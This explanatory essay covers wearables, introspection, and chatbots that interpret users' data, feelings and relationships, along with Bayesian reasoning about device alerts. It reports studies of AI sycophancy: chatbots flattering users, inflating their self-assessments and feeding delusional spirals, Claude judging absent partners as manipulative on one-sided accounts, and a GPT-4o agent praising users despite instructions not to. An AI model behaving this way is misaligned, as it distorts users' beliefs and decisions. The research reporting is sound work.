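People who connect a device don't have to describe their data, but some information still doesn't reach the chatbot. Data from Garmin, Oura and WHOOP devices reach ChatGPT through Apple Health, and OpenAI warns that some of those companies' own scores may not transfer. If the runner asks why she scored 58, the chatbot may have her heart rate and hours of sleep but not the score or the formula behind it, and it could still produce a plausible explanation.

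The columnist Geoff Fowler gave the January version ten years of his Apple Watch data, as he describes in *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). ChatGPT graded his heart health F. The grade rose to D after he connected his medical records, and it ranged from F to B when he repeated the question. His doctor considered him at very low risk of a heart attack. Anthropic's Claude, connected to the same kind of data, gave him grades from C to B−.

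Much of the bad grade came from the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that these estimates are 13% too low on average. Fowler also noticed that his resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch. ChatGPT treated the figures as a clear signal about his health, although the jumps may only have reflected differences between the watches.

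This was one man's test of an early version, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings. He also asked for a letter grade, which implies more certainty than the data can support. He found the chatbot useful for plotting his data and for narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the January version, but they used typed cases, so their results don't show how well it interprets data from a watch.

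Nolasco, Vargo and Kise (2025), in *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables*, suspect that automatic interpretation, even when accurate, stops people from working out what their data mean. They had followed people who wore an Oura Ring for a year. The wearers believed it had improved their sleep, but their recorded sleep had not changed. In interviews, many long-term users said the ring's feedback repeated what they already knew or contradicted how they felt.

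The interviews had no comparison group, and sleep may be hard to improve around work and study, as the interviewees suggested. A chatbot might make the problem worse by giving users a finished conclusion, or better by letting them ask where the conclusion came from. To find out, researchers could give people several months of their own data with an error added on purpose, such as a jump in heart rate on the day they changed watches. Half would write down their own interpretation before reading the chatbot's, and half would read the chatbot's first. The researchers could then compare how many people in each group noticed the error.

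## Machines as authorities on feelings, personality and motives

A chatbot that explains a sleep score can also answer questions about the user. The runner might ask whether she is really tired, why she keeps skipping hard sessions, whether she is the sort of person who gives up, and whether she still wants to run the marathon she entered. There is a serious case that people know their own minds less well than they think, so asking someone else these questions may be less odd than it seems.

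### Errors about one's own mind

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which something influenced people and the experimenters then asked them about it. Some people had not noticed the influence, some had not noticed their own response, and some had not realised that one caused the other. In one demonstration, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they preferred it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

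Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour seldom observe its cause and instead rely on a general theory of what usually causes such behaviour. The theory is often right. A man who blames his bad temper on too little sleep may well be correct, but a stranger who knew how little he had slept could have made the same guess.

This is a reason to be wary of relying on a chatbot to explain one's motives. Language models learn from text full of the same everyday theories, so they are good at producing the kind of plausible explanation that misled the shoppers. A long record of behavior would help more. If the runner's data showed that she skips sessions after late evenings at work and hardly ever after quiet days, she would have evidence about her motives that reflection alone might not give her.

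Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes they said people can't observe, and that several of the supporting experiments used unsuitable statistics. A reanalysis of one experiment found that people did have some access to the causes of their judgements. So it seems more useful to ask when people can report these causes than whether they can.

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, doubts that people know what they feel, let alone why. He describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none, but thinks he is usually wrong because she reads his face better than he introspects.

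Schwitzgebel's second example is vision. Most people believe they see a wide area of a desk sharply all at once. But if they stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they have to move it almost to the centre before they can tell a jack from a queen. He suspects that people overestimate the sharp area because, whenever they wonder whether some part of the desk looks clear, they look straight at it.

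Schwitzgebel admits that the card strictly tests what people can see, not what their experience is like. In the dishes example, his wife may have noticed a tight jaw and a readiness to snap, which he could have had without feeling angry. He considers this reply but doubts that it covers every such mistake. He also grants that some judgements, such as that a red object in good light looks red, are as secure as anyone could reasonably want.

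Other philosophers have resisted Schwitzgebel's conclusions. Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, examined five scientific arguments against the reliability of introspection and found them unconvincing. *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, a reply to Schwitzgebel's later book, argues that his thesis does less damage than he thinks to the traditional view that knowledge starts from one's own experience.

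Even if Schwitzgebel is right, a machine isn't necessarily a better judge of a person's feelings. His wife could see his face and had known him for years. A chatbot usually has only what people type, and they won't mention anger they haven't noticed.

### Making up one's mind

People normally accept a man's word that he has a headache, but they would want a measurement before accepting what he says about his blood pressure. Philosophers call this special standing "first-person authority". One explanation, which Schwitzgebel attacks, is that he can observe his own mind better than anyone else can.

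The philosopher Richard Moran argued instead, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), that people partly settle what they believe or intend by making up their minds. Someone who wonders whether he believes it will rain looks at the sky rather than inward. In the same way, the runner works out whether she intends to run the marathon by considering whether to run it. She thinks about her training, her sore knee and the friends she promised to run with. She forms her intention by reaching a conclusion, rather than discovering an intention she already had.

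Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts her analyst's evidence that she resents a relative, although she sees no reason for resentment. She may be right, but she knows about her resentment only as she might know about a stranger's, and Moran regards her as estranged from it.

Making a decision doesn't settle how a person will feel or act. A man can conclude that flying is safe and still be terrified on the runway. A smoker who has already failed to quit four times can sincerely intend to stop, and a machine with his record may predict his smoking next week better than he does. That prediction would be about his behaviour, though, and he can use it, perhaps by throwing out his cigarettes, while still intending to stop.

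How far the runner should defer to her watch therefore depends on what she is asking. If the question is whether she is in pain or feels rested, her sincere report nearly settles it. The watch can correct her belief that she slept eight hours, but if she feels rested after five, there is no further fact about how rested she feels for it to measure. Her report can still be wrong, because she might choose the wrong word, misremember the morning or overlook a mild ache until someone asks. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of inferring young people's mental health from their social media conversations, takes a similar view. Where a state depends partly on how a person appraises it, the paper treats self-report as fallible but more than a label for a model to reproduce.

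Personality traits are patterns of behaviour over years, and other people see much of that behaviour. If a man often keeps his colleagues waiting, they may know better than he does whether he is punctual. He also has a motive to think well of himself. A machine with a long record of what he does could in principle be a good judge too.

When a machine tells people what they intend, they may not have decided yet, so there may be no intention for it to describe correctly. Suppose a runner is unsure whether to compete in a race, and a chatbot tells her that she has lost her love of racing. If she then withdraws, the statement will look perceptive, but her withdrawal can't be used to check its accuracy because the statement helped to cause it.

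### Personality from Facebook Likes

The best-known evidence that machines can judge personality traits is Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). In the study, 86,220 volunteers answered a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A computer model then predicted each person's scores from their Facebook Likes. Friends and relatives rated some of the volunteers on a 10-item version of the questionnaire. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the ratings by friends and relatives.

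The model became more accurate with more Likes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, it needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227.

The study used the volunteers' own answers as the criterion, so it mainly compared how well others could predict what people say about themselves. This doesn't establish that the model knew people better than their friends did. Nor could it show that the model knew people better than they knew themselves, since nobody could beat the volunteers at matching their own answers. If a man calls himself patient and everyone who works with him disagrees, the study would count a model that predicts "patient" from his Likes as more accurate than a friend with a more honest opinion.

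A correlation of 0.56 also leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. Compared with guessing the average for everybody, it reduces the typical error to

√(1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.83

of its original size, a reduction of 17%. The same calculation gives 13% for the friends. A company choosing among thousands of people to advertise to might find the difference valuable, but it would hardly help someone wondering about his own character.

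Quartz's *Facebook data know you better than your own mother* points out that the friends' short questionnaire may have put them at a disadvantage. It had only about two items per trait, so it recorded their opinions imprecisely. If its reliability was about 0.77, a perfectly reliable form would have raised the friends' correlation to 0.49 / √0.77, or 0.56, and erased the gap. However, the friends did about as well as human judges had in decades of earlier studies, which counts against this explanation.

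Youyou and colleagues have better evidence from outcomes other than personality ratings. The model's judgements predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own personality scores. The Likes therefore contained information that the self-ratings missed, but this doesn't show that the model measured personality better, because a score computed from Likes can also reflect a person's age, social circle or interest in nightclubs. Volunteers could also have told the researchers directly how much they drank.

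General-purpose language models have done less well at predicting self-descriptions. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's social media posts and had them complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of the range of scores, and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes too. Someone who suspects he is unusually anxious could easily be rated about average by such a model.

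### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

Another way to test a personality profile is to ask its subject whether it is accurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) includes this test and also compares the traits a model infers from a guided conversation with scores on a standard questionnaire. A subject's approval is weak evidence, because people readily accept descriptions that would fit nearly anyone, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum or Forer effect. In a 1948 classroom demonstration, Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, which was supposedly based on each student's own test. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

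*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) studied how people judged invented predictions, including some they thought came from an AI. People who received flattering predictions considered them more valid, personal, reliable and useful, even though the predictions had no basis.

The effect depends on how many people a statement fits. "You can be sociable, but sometimes you need time alone" might fit 95 people in 100, so a person's agreement with it is almost no evidence that the system has identified anything particular to her. "You find it easier to confide in strangers than in your sister" would fit far fewer people, so agreement would be stronger evidence. A fairer test would be to show each person five profiles and ask her to pick out her own. If people chose correctly only 20% of the time, they would be doing no better than guessing, and the profiles would contain nothing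 recognisably personal, however accurate each person had thought her own.

Chatbots can also sound perceptive by rephrasing what the user has just told them, which Forer's sketch could not do. The rephrasing can be specific and true without adding any information. It deserves no extra weight under the inverse-variance rule, because it isn't independent of the user's own account, but it may feel to the user like a second opinion.

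### When an algorithm names the emotion

Devices marketed as emotion trackers often measure something simpler. Electrodermal sensors measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweating. People sweat when they are frightened or excited, so the signal can indicate arousal but can't distinguish fear from excitement.

In an experiment with 64 people, reported in *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of presenting electrodermal data: as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", and with no interpretation. The presentation significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. Participants described testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

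The sensor did have information that participants lacked, but only about their sweat. The researchers had chosen the words "engaged" and "stressed". Even a perfect sensor would not have prevented the influence, which came from the interpretation of its measurements. In a separate survey of 188 people, Hollis and colleagues found that many expected emotion trackers to measure their emotional experience objectively.

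It is less clear that the participants made a mistake. If an emotion consists partly in how a person interprets her own arousal, someone who learns to see a pounding heart as engagement may really become less stressed. Or she may change only her answer, as in the false-feedback experiments. The study relied on self-judgements, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

*The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small field study of smartwatch wearers, found that people trusted their own judgement when they were certain how they felt, although readings that suggested a worse state sometimes worried them. More positive readings cheered some people up, but a few felt that the device was dismissing their bad mood. If certainty makes people less likely to defer to the device, readings will have the most influence on those who don't know how they feel, who also have the most reason to check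 them.

### A million and a half conversations with Claude

A chatbot can offer an opinion about someone's feelings or character without any sensor. The largest study of how people use such opinions is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

Language models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would come to hold false beliefs, would hand over moral judgements to Claude, or would let Claude make or script decisions that depend on personal values. Sharma and colleagues call these risks forms of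 "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. The models also grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
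| The same, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, software development | under 1% |

In the most concerning conversations about relationships, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me". Claude had heard only one side, but it described partners as manipulative or narcissistic and told users to leave them. Users asked Claude to judge other people more often than their own worth, and the beliefs most at risk of distortion were about what other people were thinking. Claude had less evidence about this than the user did.

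Some users regretted sending partners and relatives messages that Claude had written for them. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". On Moran's account, one would expect this if they had never made up their own minds about what to say. But regret is an uncertain sign of this, because people also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the reply is unkind.

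The rates are rough. Opus 4.5 came within one level of human raters in over 95% of validation cases, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. It counts "moderate" as agreement when a human chose "mild", and the 8% figure depends on that boundary. Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small error rates. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for false beliefs, those mistakes would account for 0.05 of the 0.076% reported. Undercounting is likely too, because the filter lost roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations and users who came to regret something may never have told Claude.

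The study covers only Claude and looked at conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement deteriorated over months. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who repeatedly asked AI models for relationship advice. Personalising the models affected how receptive people were to advice, but many other changes in attitude also appeared among people who used an impersonal model, so repeated use alone may change attitudes.

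Anthropic's own summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns*, describes AI's influence on personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may be true, but the study looked for signs of risk, and a conversation without them isn't necessarily helpful. Users' approval doesn't establish that a conversation was helpful either. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, and many of those users had expressed regret.

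### Flattery and self-judgement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may explain some of these ratings. It was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes research in which models were on average 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's point of view.

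Experiments show that affirming responses from AI can change how people judge themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which most people thought they were in the wrong, then read either an affirming response or one that agreed with the majority. The affirming response raised their ratings of how right they were by 2.07 points. In the other, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives, and the difference was 1.03 points.

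The effect may be smaller because people are harder to sway about events they remember, though the studies also differed in other ways. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so it is impossible to say whether any particular participant was misled. But random assignment should have made the two groups about equally right on average, so the chatbot's manner is the likely reason they came away with different opinions of themselves.

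In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Other people may judge these traits more accurately than we judge our own, so a chatbot that merely agrees doesn't provide the main benefit of asking someone else.

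People also like flattery from chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In another part of the research, people felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points when the chatbot was neutral but only 0.13 when it was sycophantic. However, in a further study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or see that person's side less.

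Knowing that a chatbot flatters people may do little to reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study of 2,800 people, some of whom saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot was sycophantic. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Skitka's students also followed their aid despite knowing that it was fallible.

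At the extreme, flattery can feed delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. The chatbots often restated the user's idea, affirmed it and added that it had enormous implications. These logs came from conversations that had gone badly wrong, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary use. They show how restatements can stop being neutral, because each one gives the user a slightly grander account of himself to build on.

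### Does talking to a chatbot help people reflect?

People can still bring questions about themselves to chatbots. A good question can draw a person's attention to something they have overlooked, as Schwitzgebel's wife did for him, and leave them to decide what to make of it. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* recommends using AI this way, to support a person's reflection rather than answer for them.

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people were happier right after discussing a topic with a chatbot than after writing about it in a journal, and the difference was largest for the most negative topics. The chatbot's novelty may have contributed, and people can feel happier about an episode without understanding it better. In a separate study of DiaryMate, an AI journaling tool, some users adopted the model's emotional framing in place of their own.

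The most detailed evidence on reflection is less favourable. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to an agent running on GPT-4o or to answer nearly identical questions on a form. Both versions seemed to work from day to day. But in the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who had talked to the agent were afterwards less committed to their career plans, more doubtful, and had a weaker sense of purpose and meaning. The differences were small, with standardised effects between 0.04 and 0.08.

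Nepal and colleagues then coded all 17,930 turns of the conversations to find out why. The agent had instructions not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised participants in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The amount of praise had no detectable link with how participants fared, but those the agent pressed most to decide ended up the most doubtful. The form asked for each decision once, whereas the agent asked again when people hesitated.

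The pressure may have caused the doubt, since people may hold a choice less firmly if they made it to satisfy a questioner. But the researchers did not randomly assign the pressure, and people who already had doubts would have hesitated more, which would have prompted the agent to ask again. Doubt can also be useful, such as when someone discovers that she has no good reason to become a lawyer. The people who talked to the agent also scored higher on career flexibility, and a month later they were exploring a broader range of careers, though the trial did not test whether anyone chose a better one.

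Pressure from a chatbot seems more useful once a person has chosen a goal. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), a preregistered trial with 517 people, those who set career goals with an AI coach had made 0.33 standard deviations more progress after two weeks than those who had no support. They did not make significantly more progress than people who answered similar questions in writing. The coach's clearest advantage over the written questions was that people felt more accountable, and there was no sign that it worked by helping them find goals that suited them better. So the runner might use a chatbot to keep to her marathon training, but answering questions on paper may help her just as much to decide whether she wants to run.

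## When to trust the device and when to trust the body

The runner can work out whether she wants to run the marathon by thinking it over, and if she says her knee hurts, no device can prove her wrong. But she can't find out her blood pressure by thinking or by noticing how she feels. For quantities like blood pressure, she needs a way to combine a device's reading with what she feels, and to decide when the result is worth acting on.

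### From an alert to a decision

A device's sensitivity to a condition is the share of people with the condition whom it warns. Its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves alone. Neither number is the chance that a warning is right, because that also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among people like the wearer. Bayes' theorem combines the three:

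chance that an alert is right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Even if a device is equally accurate in two groups, its alerts are more likely to be correct in the group where the condition is more common. For example, a hypothetical device might have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 100,000 young adults, 0.2% of whom have the condition, it would correctly warn 180 people and wrongly warn 998, so about 15% of its alerts would be correct. Among 100,000 older people, 5% of whom have the condition, it would correctly warn 4,500 and wrongly warn 950, so about 83% would be correct.

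A symptom, or its absence, multiplies the odds of a condition by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that finding is in people with the condition than in people without it. If 60% of people with the condition have palpitations and 20% of people without it do, palpitations triple the odds. For a young adult with an alert, this raises the probability of having the condition from 15% to 35%. Having no palpitations halves the odds (40% / 80%), which lowers the probability from 15% to 8%. If a condition causes no sensations, the ratio is 1, and feeling well is no evidence either way. The calculation assumes that the symptom and the alert err independently, so it fails if the alert has already changed how the wearer feels.

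How high the probability must be before she acts depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the probability is p, acting wastes effort with probability 1 − p, and not acting misses the condition with probability p. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Here C(miss) is the extra harm of missing the condition compared with catching it. In a cancer example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an undetected case causes 95 units of harm, a detected and treated case 15, and an unneeded intervention 5. A miss therefore adds 80 units of harm, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

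Suppose that in the invented example a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for checking is then 10%, and both alerts are worth checking. The young adult without palpitations, at 8%, falls just below it. But that ratio is a guess, and if it were 19, the threshold would be 5% and she should get checked too.

Neither alert justifies treatment on its own. Suppose a check does 1 unit of harm and treating someone who doesn't have the condition does 10. Treating every older person who gets an alert would do an average of 1.7 units of harm per person, because 17% of them don't have the condition. Checking first would do only 1 unit, assuming that the check is reliable and the delay does no harm. Under these assumptions, treating at once would be better only if more than 90% of alerts were right.

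Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in 1975. A 1980 version, described in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, has two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without further tests above the higher one.

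There is no agreed way to set these thresholds. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that they depend on how ill the patient is and how much weight doctors and patients give to each risk. Two sensible people with the same alert can therefore reach different decisions. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, note that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values.

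Few people will do this arithmetic in daily life, but a rough version is often enough. The wearer can ask how common the condition is in people like her, whether her symptoms are informative, and which mistake would be worse.

### Blood pressure

Doctors usually consider high blood pressure symptomless, but many patients disagree. Of 500 patients in Nepal surveyed for *Illness and treatment beliefs in Kathmandu valley Nepalis under hypertensive care*, only 9% said they couldn't tell when their blood pressure was high. The patients most often named headache (65%) and dizziness or fainting (58%) as signs. In *Hypertension in a rural community in South Africa*, nearly 90% of participants said the condition makes people feel sick.

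Some people adjust their medication according to how they feel. *‘Doing’ hypertension* describes patients in the Philippines who took their tablets only when they felt symptoms, and a shopkeeper who raised her dose whenever she felt "high blood".

Patients' sensations may give them some information about their blood pressure. *Associations between daily home blood pressure measurements and self-reports of lifestyle* compared patients' home readings with the symptoms they reported each day. Higher pressure went with more headaches, although not significantly among women. Dizziness was linked only to diastolic pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading), and only in men. Palpitations were not linked to blood pressure. An earlier study it cites found that patients' sense of changes in their blood pressure did not match their actual levels.

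Headaches can be associated with high blood pressure across many patients and days and still be useless for judging one person's blood pressure on a given morning, because they are also common at normal pressure. A headache might also cause the high pressure rather than result from it. The way people check can make a weak link look strong. Patients interviewed for *Self-monitoring of blood pressure and self-assessment of self-care* often measured their blood pressure when something felt wrong. A man who measures only when he has a headache will sometimes see a high number and never learn how often it is just as high when he feels fine.

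So the device deserves more trust than the body, provided it actually measures blood pressure. *A Smartwatch or Just a Watch?* compared the KC08 smartwatch with a reference device in 100 adults. On average, the watch's systolic reading (the upper number) was only 3.5 mmHg too high. But individual readings ranged from about 28 mmHg too low to 35 too high, so someone with a systolic pressure of 140 could have seen 112.

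The watch's readings also varied much less between people than their blood pressure did, with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg compared with 15 on the reference device. The watch seems to have given nearly everyone a number close to the average, which kept its average error small but made it almost useless for learning about an individual wearer's blood pressure. Repeated readings on the same person differed by less than 2%, so measuring again would only have made the wearer more confident in a wrong number.

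Other models may do better than that one. *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems*, a review from September 2026, describes measuring blood pressure without a cuff as a problem consumer devices have not yet solved. It also reports a model with an average systolic error of 3.5 mmHg, but that model was tested on recorded hospital data, which is easier than taking readings from a moving wrist.

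For now, an upper-arm cuff that has passed independent testing is the better guide to blood pressure at home. Someone who feels fine but gets a high reading from such a cuff should sit quietly, repeat the measurement, and keep a record over several days to show a doctor. Someone who feels that their blood pressure is high but gets normal readings shouldn't take extra tablets. Chest pain, sudden weakness or confusion needs urgent care whatever the cuff shows.

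### Glucose

Low blood glucose, a risk for people who take insulin, usually causes shaking, sweating, hunger and confusion. But some people lose these warning signs, a condition called impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. Baxter, Baillie and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-sectional questionnaire study*, found it in 17.5% of 189 adults with type 1 diabetes at a specialist clinic. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* cites an overall prevalence of 17.6%.

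For a person with diabetes, feeling fine is decent evidence against low glucose if she usually feels her lows, but nearly worthless if her awareness of them is impaired. In an invented example, a glucose sensor and the circumstances together make a low 50% likely, the person feels no symptoms, and 5% of people with normal glucose have symptoms like those of a low for other reasons. The absence of symptoms reduces the probability of a low to 17% if she normally feels 80% of her lows, but only to 46% if she feels 20% of them.

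People may not know whether they have impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. Koutroukas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Gold and Clarke Questionnaires Identify Different People With Insulin‐Treated Diabetes*, found that the two standard questionnaires for it gave conflicting results in almost 60% of cases.

Continuous glucose monitors, small sensors worn on the skin, make it even harder to tell whether a person can feel low glucose. *The challenge of assessing impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia in diabetes* explains that the monitors' alarms can sound before glucose is low enough to cause symptoms. A person who always responds to the alarm may not know what she would have felt without it. The older questionnaires also don't distinguish between noticing low glucose from symptoms and learning of it from the sensor.

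A glucose monitor may help restore a bodily signal, even though it seems to displace one. Frequent lows blunt the body's response to further lows, but awareness can partly or fully return when people consistently avoid them. *The impact of technology on impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia* describes two small experiments in which researchers deliberately lowered volunteers' glucose. In one, six adolescents who had used monitors had stronger adrenaline and symptom responses than five who had received standard care. In the other, 11 people who had had diabetes for an average of 31 years started using monitors. Their bodies' glucose production in response to a low had improved after 18 months, though not after six, and was still weaker than in people without diabetes.

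This result is promising but preliminary, because the experiments included only 17 monitor users in total and the second had no comparison group of similar patients. Monitors also reduce severe lows in people whose bodily response does not recover. That alone is a good reason for someone with impaired awareness to rely on the alarm.

When symptoms don't match a glucose sensor's reading, the usual advice is to do a finger-prick test, which measures glucose in the blood. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind the blood when levels change quickly, so a person whose glucose is falling fast can feel low while the screen still shows a normal value.

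If she can't test at once, she should choose the action that would do less harm if she were wrong. Taking sugar unnecessarily raises glucose temporarily, while leaving a serious low untreated can end in unconsciousness, so even a modest chance of a low justifies the sugar. With an extra dose of insulin, the greater danger is in taking it unnecessarily, because it can cause a serious low. Someone who feels low but sees a high reading should therefore never take insulin to correct it before testing.

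### Blood oxygen

People can have dangerously low oxygen without feeling short of breath. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, and damaged lungs can still clear carbon dioxide while taking in too little oxygen. During the covid-19 pandemic, the NHS in England gave people fingertip pulse oximeters to use at home to catch low oxygen early. It advised them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower, and to go to the emergency department at 92% or lower.

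An oximeter estimates blood oxygen from how much red and infrared light passes through the finger, and skin pigment affects the result. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five of the NHS models on 903 patients in intensive care. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples taken at the same moment, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of using ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

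Even a difference that small has large consequences near a cutoff. When a patient's true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin.

A small upward bias in an oximeter can make high readings much more common. Suppose a patient's true oxygen saturation is 92%, and the device's readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of readings will exceed 94%. If the same device reads 1.5 points too high on average, about 40% will.

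Patients with darker skin also had fewer false alarms, and Martin and colleagues reject the simple view that oximeters work worse for them. For a home user, though, the bias is in the more dangerous direction, because missing low oxygen is usually worse than a false alarm. The devices' overall ability to tell low oxygen from adequate oxygen also tended to decline with darker skin.

The exact rates may not apply at home, because critically ill patients can have poor circulation in their fingers, which worsens the effect of skin tone. But the bias has been found with other oximeters besides these five. *The Silent Saboteur* cites an earlier American study of patients whose oximeters showed 92% to 96%. Their true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

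Martin and colleagues advise giving trends more weight than single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. If an oximeter always reads 1.5 points too high, a fall from 97% to 93% will still show as a four-point fall. The real fall may be somewhat larger, since all five devices read too high at low oxygen levels and too low at high ones. A user's usual reading when healthy is a better point of comparison than a cutoff meant for everybody.

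If an oximeter reading stays low after someone warms their hand, removes nail polish and tries another finger, it deserves attention even if they feel well. A normal reading doesn't make severe breathlessness safe to ignore. The oximeter may be wrong, and asthma, a heart problem or a clot in the lung can make someone seriously ill while their oxygen is still normal.

### Irregular pulse alerts

Many watches check for atrial fibrillation, which increases the risk of stroke. It can come and go, and some people never feel it. People wear the usual portable heart monitor for a day or two, but they wear a watch for months. *Monitoring Atrial Fibrillation Using Wearable Digital Technologies* lists catching intermittent and symptomless episodes among the watch's main advantages over the monitor.

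The Apple Heart Study, summarised in *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, monitored 419,297 people for a median of 117 days, and 2,161 of them (0.52%) received an alert. The researchers mailed these people an ECG patch to wear for up to a week, and 450 returned one with usable data. The patches detected atrial fibrillation in 34% of those 450. When an alert occurred while someone was wearing the patch, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation at that moment 84% of the time.

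*Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* goes too far in taking the second figure to mean that 84% of all alerts are accurate. Only people who had already received one alert got a patch, and they were much more likely to have an arrhythmia than ordinary watch owners. The 34% probably understates the share of first alerts that are right, because an intermittent rhythm can easily be absent during the week of the patch. The study doesn't show by how much, and most of the people who received alerts never returned a usable patch.

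The patches found atrial fibrillation in 35% of those aged 65 or over, almost the same as in the whole group. Atrial fibrillation is much more common in older people, so their alerts should have been right more often, as in the invented example. Perhaps older hearts also produce more irregular beats of other kinds, which would make false alerts more common. A device's specificity, like the base rate, can change with its users.

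*Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes an algorithm for Apple Watch data that had 98% sensitivity and 90.2% specificity in patients about to have treatment for their heart rhythm. In outpatients who reported having atrial fibrillation, both figures fell to about 68%. Some of those self-reports may have been mistaken, which would account for part of the fall. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the algorithm's likelihood ratio dropped from 10 to about 2. For someone with a 2% chance of atrial fibrillation, an alert would raise the chance to 17% with the first ratio and only 4% with the second.

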